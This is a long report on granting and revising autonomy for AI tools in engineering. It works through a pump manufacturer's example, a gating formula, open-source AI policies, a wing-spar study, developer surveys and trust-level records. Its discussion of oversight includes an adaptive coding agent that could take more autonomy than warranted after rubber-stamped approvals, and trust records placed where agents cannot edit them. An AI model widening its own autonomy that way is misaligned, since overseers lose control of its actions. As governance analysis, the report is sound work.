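In an expected-cost model, a large enough saving can offset any harm. With the figures above, skipping about 830,000 reviews would offset one faulty overpressure change. Some harms should not be offset in this way. The person standing beside the pump when the casing bursts gets nothing from the saved reviews and never agreed to the exchange. The company might not survive the loss either, in which case later savings could not make up for it. The company is also least able to estimate the probabilities that matter most here.

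For harms like these, the company can set *hard limits*, rules that no saving can override. It might decide, for example, that no change to the overpressure code takes effect until an engineer who could have written it has examined it, and that no agent may send commands to a bench while a pump is under pressure.

A hard limit has to be one the company can meet. "No casing may ever burst" would forbid making pumps at all, whoever writes the code. A cap on how often faults occur is more workable, but it applies to the engineers as well as the tool. Suppose the company allows at most one faulty overpressure change in 1,000 years. If engineers make four changes a year by hand and get 1 per cent of them wrong, they introduce one faulty change every 25 years, which is 40 times the limit. In that case the company needs something like a mechanical relief valve, which protects people from a mistake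 in the code regardless of who made it.

When a project rejects AI-generated content, someone will eventually ask for an exception. The developers of QEMU, an open-source program that imitates computer hardware, discussed one in May 2026. They had declined all AI-generated content, mainly because a model might reproduce copyrighted code. *[PATCH v2] docs/devel* (Bonzini, 2026) proposed allowing it where any copyrighted code would be easy to remove and unlikely to spread: tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Core code would stay off limits unless a maintainer (a developer in charge of part of the project) agreed beforehand.

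Another developer, Peter Maydell, objected to that last clause. He argued that if the rule exists to spare maintainers work, a maintainer can reasonably volunteer for more. But if it exists to limit how much code the project might have to remove later, one person shouldn't be able to waive it, because the whole project bears the damage. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer can sometimes tell that code is too specific to QEMU to have been copied. Maydell's distinction is more useful to the pump manufacturer, whose reviewers may waive a limit that protects their own time but not one that protects the people who use the pump.

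### Comparison with the existing process

The cost model treats every display change alike. In practice a company often puts a check, or *gate*, between the tool and its use, and sends whatever the gate refuses to the fallback. Tan derives a condition under which this arrangement produces correct work at least as often as the existing process would have done:

gain ≥ *P*(*E*) × [*q* − *η* − *γ*].

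The gain is the increase in the probability that the finished work meets the requirement. The other symbols are:

- *E*: the event that the gate accepts the tool's output, and *P*(*E*) its probability;
- *q*: the failure rate that the existing process would have had on those same accepted tasks;
- *η* (eta): the share of accepted outputs that violate the written specification;
- *γ* (gamma): the share of accepted outputs that satisfy the specification but not the real requirement.

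Suppose that a gate accepts 70 per cent of the tool's alarm changes. Engineers would have got 4 per cent of those changes wrong. Of the tool's versions, 1 per cent violate the specification and another 2 per cent (*γ*) satisfy it but are still wrong. The gain is then at least 0.7 × (4 − 1 − 2), or 0.7 percentage points. If each fault costs 50,000, that is worth 350 per change, before counting any labour saved. If the specification is worse and *γ* is 4 per cent, the lower bound on the gain falls to −0.7 points.

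The formula gives only a lower bound on the true gain, so a negative figure does not prove that the tool makes things worse. Some outputs may violate the specification and still meet the requirement, for example when the specification is stricter than it needs to be. Tan's exact version adds the share of such outputs, *ω* (omega), inside the brackets. *ω* lies between zero and *η*, which bounds the true gain from below and above.

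| Case, with 70% of outputs accepted | *q* | *η* | *γ* | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Weaker specification | 4% | 1% | 4% | −0.7 to 0 |
| Gate accepts mostly easy changes | 1.5% | 1% | 2% | −1.05 to −0.35 |
| Sound check | 4% | 0 | 2% | 1.4 |

The easy-changes case is the most likely to mislead a company. Its engineers may get 4 per cent of all alarm changes wrong but only 1.5 per cent of the simple ones that the gate tends to accept. Using the overall figure in the formula would then show an improvement where there is certainly a loss. With a sound check *η* is zero, and if the specification were also perfect, the gain could not be negative, however unreliable the tool or the engineers. But the earlier evidence on faulty specifications suggests that a perfect specification is a strong assumption.

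Tan admits that *γ* may be difficult or impossible to estimate exactly, but the company can avoid estimating it separately. The terms *η* + *γ* − *ω* add up to the share of accepted outputs that fail the real requirement. Engineers can estimate this share by checking a sample of accepted outputs against that requirement, then subtract it from *q*. To estimate *q*, other engineers have to do some of the same tasks without seeing the tool's work. For an output whose gate is a calibrated threshold, the company should use the calibrated upper limit in place of *η*, for the reasons that apply to *p* in the cost model.

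The comparison also assumes that the fallback does as well on the refused tasks as the existing process would have done. That may be false if the tool's rejected draft misleads an engineer who starts from it. In the original example, a fallback that fails 3 percentage points more often on the 30 per cent of tasks that are refused raises the overall failure rate by 0.9 points, which is more than the guaranteed gain. Hiding the rejected draft from the engineer would help.

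Tan's formula applies only to recurring kinds of task, so it can't be used for a one-off design decision. Tan doesn't offer a version for human review, where there is no guaranteed limit on the faults that reviewers accept. The formula also counts every fault equally, although a missing alarm is worse than one with a cosmetic flaw.

### Rejecting a tool that makes few mistakes

An AI tool with a low failure rate can still be the wrong choice, most obviously when an established tool already does the job. If the company wants every pressure on the display in kilopascals instead of bar, a short script will make the change the same way each time. Having a language model edit 300 files one by one adds a chance of error with no benefit. In his proposal for QEMU, Bonzini prefers such deterministic tools for mechanical changes and suggests asking an AI for help only if the contributor doesn't know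 how to use one. The AI can then write the script, so an engineer has one script to check instead of 300 edits.

When nobody can reliably tell good output from bad, a trial cannot bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 100 per cent, however many outputs the tool produces. Maydell worried about this in QEMU's documentation, because code has to compile and pass tests, but for documentation "the only guardrails are human eyeballs". He added that documentation should record what the developers intended, and that a model which writes it from the code will record whatever the code happens to do. Tsirkin pointed out that AI is a great help to developers who are not native speakers of English. Both can be right, since an engineer who knows what a function is for can judge a corrected sentence far more easily than a whole generated manual.

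For the same reason, the pump manufacturer could refuse to let the tool produce a hazard analysis, because nobody can confirm that the analysis is complete, but still let it suggest additions, which engineers can judge one by one.

Legal and contractual bars work like hard limits, because a lower failure rate doesn't remove them. For example, a customer's contract may forbid the company to send drawings to an outside service, though running a model on the company's own machines might solve that. Copyright problems are harder to solve. QEMU requires contributors to certify that they have the legal right to submit their code, and it isn't clear how anyone can do so for text that a model may have copied. Bonzini notes that projects that accept AI-assisted code have not had serious legal trouble so far, but also that volunteers lack a company's lawyers.

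Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) records that the Linux distribution's council banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. No test of the tool's output could answer two of the ethical objections reported in heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, wasted energy and the treatment of workers.

Finally, a tool can produce more work than its reviewers have time to check. The Kubernetes project Kyverno adopted an AI policy after somebody opened 20 pull requests in 15 minutes (CNCF, *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI*, 2026). The cost model sets the cost of each review at 60 however many there are, which is only accurate while reviewers have time to spare. If each review instead displaces other work worth 300, the threshold for rejecting the tool falls to 3 per cent, but the threshold for autonomous use rises from 0.2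 to 1 per cent. A shortage of reviewers can therefore seem to justify letting a mediocre tool work autonomously.

The model assumes that every change is worth making, so it leaves out the option of making fewer changes. When changes cost almost nothing to produce, many are not worth making. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project, requires a change to be worth more than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. It calls contributions that fall short "extractive" and suggests making them smaller or more useful. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a supervised display change costs the pump manufacturer 261, so the company should not move a label if the move is worth only 100.

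### What open-source projects have decided

Open-source projects are good examples of these grounds in use because they publish their rules and many depend on volunteer reviewers. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classifies 281 policies on AI contributions, most of them from projects among GitHub's 2,000 most popular.

| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
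| Permit or encourage AI in code | 83.3% |
| Require a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Hold the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbid AI in code | 14.9% |
| Forbid AI in any contribution | 5.3% |

Hora and colleagues use "a high level of involvement" to mean that contributors must, for example, understand, review and test what they submit. Most of these projects have therefore chosen supervised use. But only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects had a policy, so the figures cover only projects that have considered the question and written down their answer.

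LLVM's current policy is an example of supervised use. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking others to review it, and they remain fully accountable for the result. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, as well as automated reviewers that publish comments no one has read. The one exception is a bot that maintains a particular set of build files. The policy also cites a contribution that came with a machine-checked proof as an example of a valuable contribution, since the proof is strong evidence that the change is correct and worth a reviewer's time.

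The Zig programming language project rejects AI almost completely. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids AI-generated code and prose, and also forbids using language models to translate, correct spelling or find bugs. The ban on using them to find bugs is hard to explain by their failure rates, because a maintainer can usually confirm a reported bug.

Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, gives a different reason. A maintainer often spends longer helping a newcomer finish a first contribution than writing the code would take, and this is worthwhile only if the newcomer learns and comes back. Zig already receives more contributions than its core team can handle, and most of the AI-based ones were bad, including code that did not compile and first submissions of 10,000 lines. Cro accepts that someone could use AI and be a valuable contributor, but sees no reason to take a chance on such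 people when there are plenty of others.

This policy is sensible for a project with more applicants than its reviewers can handle. Only part of the argument applies to a company that has already hired its engineers. If the tool makes every simple display change, junior engineers will not learn the display code, and in a few years nobody may be able to review the alarm logic. LLVM forbids AI on tasks reserved for beginners for much the same reason.

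A ban can also keep out good work. Willison (2026) reports that the developers of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, made Bun compile four times faster by changing their own version of Zig, but did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A core Zig contributor explained that the project would have declined that patch anyway, which weakens the example. It is hard to measure how much good work a ban keeps out, because most of the work it deters is never submitted.

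RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* finds that complete bans tend to cluster in lower-level system software, where reviewers' time is scarcest. Much other software also depends on these projects, so the harm a fault could cause may explain part of the pattern.

Open-source rules on AI contributions are changing quickly, with some projects moving to allow them and others to restrict them. Debian, an influential Linux distribution, voted in August 2026 to allow them. In *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, Prakash (2026) expects other projects to do the same. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that members of the code-hosting association Codeberg had voted a month earlier, by 358 to 144, to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects on its platform. Hora and colleagues recorded that the search engine Meilisearch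 required contributors to disclose their use of AI. By 11 November, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed Meilisearch as refusing AI-generated content in outside contributions. That wording leaves Meilisearch's own developers free to use the same tools, presumably because the project knows who they are and can hold them responsible for their work.

### The case against full autonomy

All of the criteria so far allow autonomous use if the evidence is good enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that fully autonomous agents should be ruled out whatever their test results. They define such an agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, and argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over control.

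The case against full autonomy is strongest when a company cannot estimate the cost of an uncaught error. An engineer can list the damage a tool could do if it may only edit label files, but nobody can do this for an agent that can create and run any program. Guardrails cover only what their designers foresaw, while the agent can keep producing new processes outside them, and steps that are harmless individually may combine to do harm. Without an estimate of the cost, a low failure rate cannot justify the risk. A good record may even increase the risk, because people are more likely to place unwarranted trust in a system that is usually right. If an agent under some human control can deliver most of the benefit, it would be foolish to risk an unlimited loss for the rest.

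Mitchell and colleagues point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only when they compared different warning systems. The example supports the need for independent evidence at least as much as the need for human control, because an officer who saw only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it.

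The scope of the argument depends on the words "beyond predefined constraints". The pump manufacturer's label changes, which take effect if a script approves them, are in autonomous use but are far from full autonomy in this sense. A coding agent confined to a copy of the system also seems acceptable. But the paper's scale of agents puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level, without mentioning constraints, and that would include most of the coding agents that engineers now use. The narrower reading is more defensible. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit dates from February 2025, and agents that write and run code have since become clearly useful, but confining them preserves most of that usefulness.

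The main reply is that refusing a better tool also causes harm. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this argument, that strong AI could counterbalance human error. Suppose that engineers get 10 display changes in 1,000 wrong and the tool would get one wrong. A company that rejects the tool then delivers nine extra faults per 1,000 changes, and a customer who misses an alarm because of one is harmed just as much as if the tool had caused it. People tend to overlook this harm because it comes from carrying on as before.

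The reply is right about rejection, but it supports autonomy less strongly. If the company uses the tool and keeps its reviewers, who catch 60 per cent of the faults, it delivers 0.4 faults in 1,000 changes instead of 10. Using the tool prevents nine of those 9.6 faults, and the review prevents only 0.6. For the display, those 1,000 reviews cost 60,000 and prevent about 30,000 of harm, so the company could reasonably drop them. For the overpressure code, the same reviews would prevent about 30 million of harm. The company should keep them even if the tool is ten times better than its engineers, and it does not yet know whether the tool is better at all.

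## Assigning autonomy to each step of a workflow

The pump manufacturer has so far set the tool's autonomy task by task, but a single task can contain different kinds of steps. To add an alarm to the operator display, someone has to decide when it should sound, write its label, write and compile the code, and try it beside a running pump. A permission could cover the whole tool, a type of task or a single step.

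### Why one verdict on a tool is too coarse

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's own AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models after training, which Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes as complex inference coding. A company that applied the 46 per cent figure to every task would underestimate the agents at monitoring and overestimate them at inference coding.

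Separate permissions for each type of task would fix that, but a success rate still doesn't determine the permission. If the serving code has a sound check, a low success rate on it would mostly mean extra attempts, whereas an unchecked monitor that is wrong one time in five could let a whole training run go to waste. The agents could therefore deserve more autonomy on the work they do worse. The main reason to set permissions for each step is that steps within one task often differ in whether a good check exists.

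### Five arrangements

Tan divides a workflow into units small enough that one arrangement suits the whole unit. There are five types, and the one that relies on human judgement has two forms.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it guarantees | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check (Type A) | A program checks each AI-made artefact against an approved specification | Every accepted artefact meets the specification, if the check is sound | Autonomous use |
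| Calibrated acceptance (Type B) | A score decides, with a threshold set from marked examples | At a stated confidence, few accepted outputs violate the specification, and the gate accepts at least a stated share | Autonomous use |
| Human adjudication (Type C) | AI drafts, and an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects | No draft goes out without a recorded acceptance | Supervised use |
| Human judgement with AI advice (Type C) | An authorised person does the work, and AI material stays labelled as advice | The result is that person's own | Supervised use, of the advice only |
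| Retained tool (Type D) | An established deterministic tool does the work | No AI output replaces the tool's | Rejection |
| No AI (Type E) | Usually, people do the work | No AI artefact contributes | Rejection |

The letters do not rank strength. A deterministic check of a narrow specification and a calibrated threshold for a broad one cover different things, so the check is not stronger than the threshold. The human arrangements guarantee only that someone with authority made the decision.

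### The order of questions

To assign a step, the company works down a list and stops at the first arrangement that applies:

1. Does an established deterministic tool already do the step, with validation evidence and a stated range of use, and would AI add nothing worthwhile? If so, keep the tool.
2. Can AI contribute something useful, and does the company allow it to? If not, leave AI out.
3. Does it make sense for an AI-made artefact to become the finished result, and does the company allow that? If not, AI may only advise.
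4. Is there an approved specification, with evidence of its fidelity, and a working check, with evidence of its soundness? If so, use the deterministic check.
5. Is there an approved specification and a calibrated threshold, for a recurring kind of task and a fixed version of the tool? If so, use calibrated acceptance.
6. Otherwise, an authorised person has to accept each draft.

For the new alarm, the pump manufacturer might answer as follows.

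| Step | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the pressure at which the alarm sounds | Engineer decides, AI advises | The company doesn't let a tool set pressure limits |
| Write the label | Deterministic check | A script compares it with the approved list |
| Write the alarm logic | Engineer accepts each draft | No checkable specification exists yet |
| Compile the code | Retained tool | AI would add nothing to the compiler |
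| Confirm that an operator can hear the alarm | No AI | Someone has to stand by the pump and listen |

A check doesn't count until someone has written it. The company can record the deterministic check for the alarm logic as a target, but an engineer has to approve each draft until the specification and the check are ready.

None of the six questions is about how much harm a fault would do. Harm can affect the answer only through what the company allows at the second and third questions. If the company allowed AI to write the overpressure code and had a sound check for it, that code would get the same arrangement as a display label. The company therefore needs to apply its cost estimates and hard limits before it starts on the questions.

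### Whether the evidence exists yet

After a company chooses an arrangement for a step, it needs adequate evidence for every condition the arrangement depends on before using it. Tan records the evidence for each condition as one of four kinds: a mathematical proof, data, a decision by someone with the authority to make it, or engineering evidence such as tests and reviews. Until every condition has adequate evidence, AI takes no part in the step and the existing process continues.

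Human approval has conditions too. The company has to name the engineer who accepts drafts of the alarm logic, give that engineer the authority to refuse them, and record the engineer's reasons and what the AI contributed. Under Tan's rules, the step would not be ready if the approval process were only a formality.

Tan first applied the scheme to an existing record, an April 2026 analysis of a segment of a wing spar (the main beam inside an aircraft wing). The audit found none of the 22 items ready. Fourteen needed a person to accept an AI-made artefact, six needed human judgement with AI advice, and two belonged to established tools. The record had presented some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence showed only unrecorded human judgements. The engineering was not necessarily wrong. For example, the program that calculated the stresses had balanced the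 forces to machine precision, but the record cited no validation evidence for it. Other companies that audit their AI-assisted work may well get a similar result.

### The wing-spar study

Tan then analysed the spar segment again, this time fixing the arrangements, tools and acceptance criteria beforehand. The segment is a tapered aluminium beam 2.4 metres long, clamped at one end and loaded at the other. The analysis had 17 steps, all ready before it began.

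| Arrangement | Steps |
|---|---|
| Deterministic check (1) | Writing the CAD program that generates the geometry |
| Retained tool (6) | Dividing the geometry into a mesh; preparing and checking the input files; calculating stresses; extracting results; evaluating the criteria; assembling the report's numbers |
| Human adjudication (4) | Specifying the geometry; judging whether the CAD model is adequate in other respects; turning the acceptance criteria into exact rules; writing the report's text |
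| Human judgement with AI advice (6) | Choosing loads and simplifications; judging the mesh; judging the analysis; interpreting the results; responding to unresolved criteria; reviewing the whole study |

No step used calibrated acceptance, and none excluded AI on principle.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker or to the reference program that an engineer had adopted. The checker ran the program, loaded the resulting geometry in a fresh process and made 23 checks on properties such as the number of faces, areas and hole positions, most of them to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The program passed all 23 at the first attempt. If it had failed, Claude would have received a list of the failed requirements and had two more attempts. If those had also failed, a program written by an engineer would have had to pass the same checks.

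Tan's tests of the checker are more informative than the tool's single pass. Before the trial, the checker rejected all 15 deliberately altered versions of the reference geometry, including one with a hole moved by a millimetre. One clean trial supports an upper bound of only 95 per cent on the tool's failure rate. The checker also looked for forbidden actions such as network access, but Tan did not demonstrate that the operating system isolated the AI-written code. The study therefore only partly met the condition that the tool can affect nothing except the output being checked.

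The problem arose later, in steps that used no AI. This kind of analysis divides the part into a mesh of small elements and calculates the stress in each. If the mesh is fine enough, a finer one should give nearly the same stress. Tan's rule allowed the stress to change by at most 5 per cent between the medium mesh, with 12,152 elements, and the fine one, with 47,046.

| Quantity, at the highest upward load | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Allowed change |
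|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in the flange | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | 5% |
| Stress in the stiffeners | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | 5% |
| Stress in the web | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | 5% |
| Buckling factor (at least 1.5 needed) | 4.84 | 4.83 | 0.1% | 1% |

The buckling criteria passed. The flange stress looked safe at 53 per cent of the metal's 469 MPa yield strength, but it was still rising as the mesh got finer, so its converged value was unknown. The evaluation program therefore did not pass any of the four stress criteria, which cover two load levels in each direction, and they went to engineering judgement. Tan recorded them as unresolved and changed neither the design nor the criteria.

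The stress rule was faulty. It excluded the first 20 centimetres of the flange to avoid a misleading peak near the clamped end, but it did not cover the opposite end, where the load enters and where the highest remaining stress occurred. AI had helped to draft the criteria, and Tan had approved them. The approved rule therefore did not fully capture what was intended, and the check on the AI-written program could not have revealed this.

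After recording the verdicts, Tan tried excluding the loaded end as well. The stress in the middle of the flange then changed by only 0.2 per cent between meshes, but the stress in the stiffeners still did not converge. Because Tan had fixed the rule in advance, this calculation helped to explain the result but could not change it to a pass. The pump manufacturer can do the same with little effort by writing down what will count as acceptable before the tool produces anything.

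This is a single case, and one person designed the framework, divided up the work, approved the criteria and made every engineering judgement. Tan does not claim that the workflow as a whole is dependable or that the spar is safe, and had no manual analysis to compare against, so the study cannot show whether AI saved time. It does show that engineers can follow the procedure on a real analysis, and that a result may not pass even when its numbers look good. Other engineers, working independently, might divide the work differently and reach different arrangements.

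### Starting from harm

Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, start from the question that Tan's list leaves out. In their method, a company rates each use of a language model on two scales, autonomy and impact. Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how much harm a wrong output could do. The researchers take the idea of autonomy levels from driving automation standards, and relate the two scales to the severity and controllability of a failure in functional safety standards.

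Otten and colleagues' four autonomy levels are assisted, guided, supervised and fully automated. At their guided level, an engineer must approve each suggestion, which is supervised use as defined in this report. At their supervised level, the model works alone while people monitor it and step in when necessary, so it is closer to autonomous use.

Combining the two ratings gives one of four risk levels, each with its own requirements.

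| Risk | Typical use | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Looking up documents | Ordinary quality management and a person who checks plausibility |
| Low | Checking requirements for consistency | Monitoring, and explanations of the output |
| Medium | Generating requirements or test cases | Validation before use, and a person who confirms correctness |
| High | Changing configurations or control logic with high autonomy | Comprehensive validation, a fallback, and human oversight at all times |

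The framework is quick to apply and makes it hard to overlook the overpressure code. But autonomy is one of its inputs, so the company has to propose a level of autonomy, see what that level would require, and work backwards to one it can support. The tool's failure rate is not an input, so two tasks with success rates of 79 and 25 per cent would get the same risk level if their autonomy and impact were the same. A sound check doesn't change either rating, though it could supply part of the validation that the higher levels need. The two approaches work reasonably well together, because the company can use Otten and colleagues' ratings to decide how strong the evidence must be and Tan's questions to find out what kind of evidence a step can have.

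### What developers would delegate

In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) asked 860 Microsoft developers in 2025 where they did and did not want AI in their work, and condensed the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines. On average, 91 per cent of those rating a guideline considered it relevant to their work and 89 per cent favoured adopting it, excluding those who were unsure.

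| Guideline, in brief | Developers who want to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Use AI for routine tasks that people can verify, under human oversight | 97% |
| Have AI work in small, reviewable steps and hold consequential changes for sign-off | 94% |
| Forbid AI to change production systems or security settings on its own | 86% |
| Forbid AI to make or finalise security- and performance-critical decisions | 84% |
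| Forbid AI to certify its own output | 83% |
| Limit AI's role in mentoring | 61% |

Like Tan, these developers would delegate work that they can verify. They differ in how much they rely on a person's approval. Most want it for any consequential change, whatever automatic checks exist. Some doubted that this reliance on approval could last. One wrote that people "are not going to be able to keep up" and wanted better automatic gates instead.

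*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how much autonomy developers would accept, using answers from 448 people in what appears to be the same 2025 survey. It sorts 1,535 answers about particular tasks into five levels of autonomy. In 74 per cent of the answers, the developer wanted to approve AI's work before it took effect, or to give AI a smaller role or none. In 10 per cent, the developer would let AI go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and in 16 per cent, the developer would accept full automation.

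The odds that developers would accept more autonomy were 1.67 times as high for testing, review and security work as for writing code, and 0.42 times as high for design and planning. Even within testing and review, many developers would hand over test writing and security scans but keep the final say in code review.

These surveys record what developers want, which is weak evidence of what a tool can safely do. *You Shall Not Pass!* found that developers were more willing to let AI make decisions in work they found demanding, and less willing in work they identified with. Neither factor has much to do with how often the tool is wrong. The pump manufacturer can still use such preferences to predict where its engineers will resist giving a tool a permission, or will stop doing required checks.

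### Why approved steps do not make an approved workflow

The finished work can be wrong even if every step in a workflow has the right arrangement, the evidence is ready and each result passes. Tan's guarantees are local, meaning that each one holds only if its step receives valid inputs.

For example, the supplier's data sheet for the pump casing may give the limit as 16 bar of absolute pressure, while the pump's sensor measures pressure above that of the atmosphere, which is about 1 bar. An engineer copies "16 bar" into the specification, and the tool writes code that stops the motor when the reading passes 16. The code passes a sound check because it matches the specification, and the compiler translates it correctly. The pump then keeps running until the absolute pressure is about 17 bar, 1 bar more than the casing can safely take.

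A requirement can also depend on more than one step, so reviewing each step separately can miss it. Suppose the new alarm sounds at 15 bar, the pump stops at 16, and different engineers approved the two limits. If the pressure rises by 1 bar in two seconds, the operator has two seconds to react before the pump stops. Neither engineer has checked the requirement to warn the operator in time to act, because it depends on both limits.

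Tan therefore asks for evidence that the steps together cover the whole requirement, and accepts that this is usually a matter of judgement rather than proof. Automatic checks can make gaps in coverage more likely. If the company tells a reviewer to look only at what the checks leave out, and the reviewer wrongly believes the checks cover a requirement, nobody examines that requirement.

The steps' failure rates don't combine simply either. If each of 17 steps has a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance that all 17 are right is 84 per cent when the failures are independent, 83 per cent if no two failures ever coincide, and 99 per cent if they always do. To guarantee 99 per cent for the whole workflow without knowing how failures coincide, the company would need to limit each step's failure rate to about 0.06 per cent, and showing this would take about 5,100 clean trials per step. These figures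 cover only whether each step does its own job, so they leave out both pump examples. But a later step may catch an earlier mistake, so the workflow may do better than its weakest step suggests.

Errors in different steps may also share a cause. AI contributed to 11 of the 17 steps in the wing-spar study, including the evidence Tan consulted when judging the CAD model. If a model misreads a drawing, it may write the wrong geometry and then assemble evidence that the geometry is right. Tan does not claim that the steps are independent, and leaves a theory of how their guarantees combine to future work.

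The study included some protection between steps. The meshing program accepted only geometry that had passed the check, the stress calculation could not start until all 21 input files had passed a separate checker, and the evaluation program accepted only approved criteria. Controls like these stop someone from using an old or substituted file, but they cannot detect an approved number that is wrong. All 17 steps were ready, and the step that evaluated the criteria counted as a pass because the program had applied them correctly. The stress results still remained unresolved.

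Dividing the work more finely makes each step easier to check but creates more places where a requirement can be lost. The pump manufacturer should therefore list the requirements for the finished alarm and stop function, and name a step or a person responsible for each. It also needs to test the assembled pump against the original documents. The supplier's sheet gives absolute pressure, so an engineer should raise the pressure on a protected rig and measure it with a separate gauge that also reads absolute pressure. The engineer would find the pump still running at 16.5 bar. The same test would show how long an operator has between the alarm and the stop.

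## Setting and changing trust levels in operation

Suppose the new alarm passes its test on the rig and the pump manufacturer lets the tool work on the operator display. The evidence behind that decision soon starts to go out of date, because the vendor will update the model, engineers will think of new jobs for the tool, and the one reviewer who understands the alarm logic may leave. The company therefore needs to record a *trust level*, which is the permission a tool currently holds for a kind of task, together with the tool version it covers, the date it expires, and the conditions for raising or lowering it.

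| Part of the trust level | Entry for wording and layout changes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Existing display pages; no alarm logic, and no files that the overpressure code also uses |
| Version | One model, with fixed instructions, documents and connected programs |
| Permission | Supervised use |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or as soon as any part of the version changes |
| Raised if | Independent engineers find no fault in 1,490 first submissions, and the head of display software agrees |
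| Lowered if | A change goes outside the scope, or the measured failure rate passes 4.2 per cent |

Both figures come from the earlier cost model for the display. The expiry date matters because a permission without one continues until someone ends it, which usually nobody does. With a date, the tool loses the permission unless someone reviews the evidence again. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly treats an agent's authority as a reversible state that current evidence has to keep justifying, rather than something that simply grows as the agent matures.

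The company also has to keep the record somewhere the tool cannot edit. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), each of an agent's skills has a file with a field for its trust level, which AI agents cannot edit. The files are under version control, so every change of level is recorded. Because levels are set per skill, a sales agent can qualify leads by itself but, on the same call, only draft contract terms, which have no effect.

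### Permission and the trust people feel

A trust level is different from the trust that engineers feel. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust but also on workload, people's confidence in their own skill and the effort of using the automation. An engineer with a deadline tomorrow may rely on a tool they distrust, so heavy use is poor evidence that a tool is reliable.

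People can rely on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fail to match what automation can do, and all of them could affect the pump manufacturer.

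*Calibration* is how well the level of trust matches the automation's capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between different levels of capability. An engineer who handles 30 changes a week would see a fault about every 33 weeks from a tool that fails on 0.1 per cent of changes, and about every seven weeks from one that fails on 0.5 per cent. The engineer would probably feel that either tool hardly ever goes wrong, but under the cost model only the first can work alone. *Specificity* is how far trust depends on the particular function and moment. An engineer whose trust has low specificity will trust the alarm logic because the labels are good, and will trust Tuesday's model because Monday's was good.

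The company can't fix this by choosing sceptical reviewers. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for the others. The number of planted faults people detect is a better guide to who should review.

Some tools now adjust their own autonomy to what users seem to want. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents and found them frustrated with deciding how much autonomy to give the agents. The paper's own coding agent, also called Hedwig, learns from a developer's decisions and feedback across sessions. It asks less often about work on which it has earned trust and more often about unfamiliar work. This should make supervision less tedious, but overtrust could also lead the agent to take more autonomy than it should. If a tired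 developer approves forty changes without reading them, the agent may learn that such changes need no approval. The pump manufacturer could use such a tool safely if it sets an upper limit on the tool's autonomy and lets the tool adjust itself only below that limit.

### The usual sequence

Most published schemes raise a tool's autonomy through similar stages. In the first stage, the tool does the task alongside the existing process, and its output has no effect. *The Agentic Company OS* calls this level *shadow*. The pump engineers make each display change as usual, without seeing the tool's version, and someone compares the two afterwards. This takes extra work, but the company measures the tool and the engineers on the same tasks, so it also learns the engineers' failure rate.

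Suppose the two versions differ in substance in 12 of 100 changes. A third engineer examines those 12 and finds the tool wrong in five and the original engineer wrong in three. Faults that both versions share do not show up as differences, so the third engineer should examine some of the other 88 as well.

Shadow running works less well for agents that take actions. If an agent proposes restarting the bench controller and nobody does it, the agent never sees how the controller responds. The company can then assess the agent's first command, but not the later ones that would depend on that response. A copy of the system is a better place to start with these agents.

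The next stage is supervised use, which shows how well the tool handles real requests and how many of its faults reviewers catch. After that, the company can allow autonomous use on tasks it can undo. Whether a task is reversible often depends on timing. A wrong label is easy to remove before the next quarterly release but expensive to remove once it is on 3,000 pumps. Opening a valve on a pump under pressure is never reversible.

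Finally, the company can widen the scope to new kinds of task. Each should start again in shadow or supervised use, because the record on labels provides almost no evidence about alarms.

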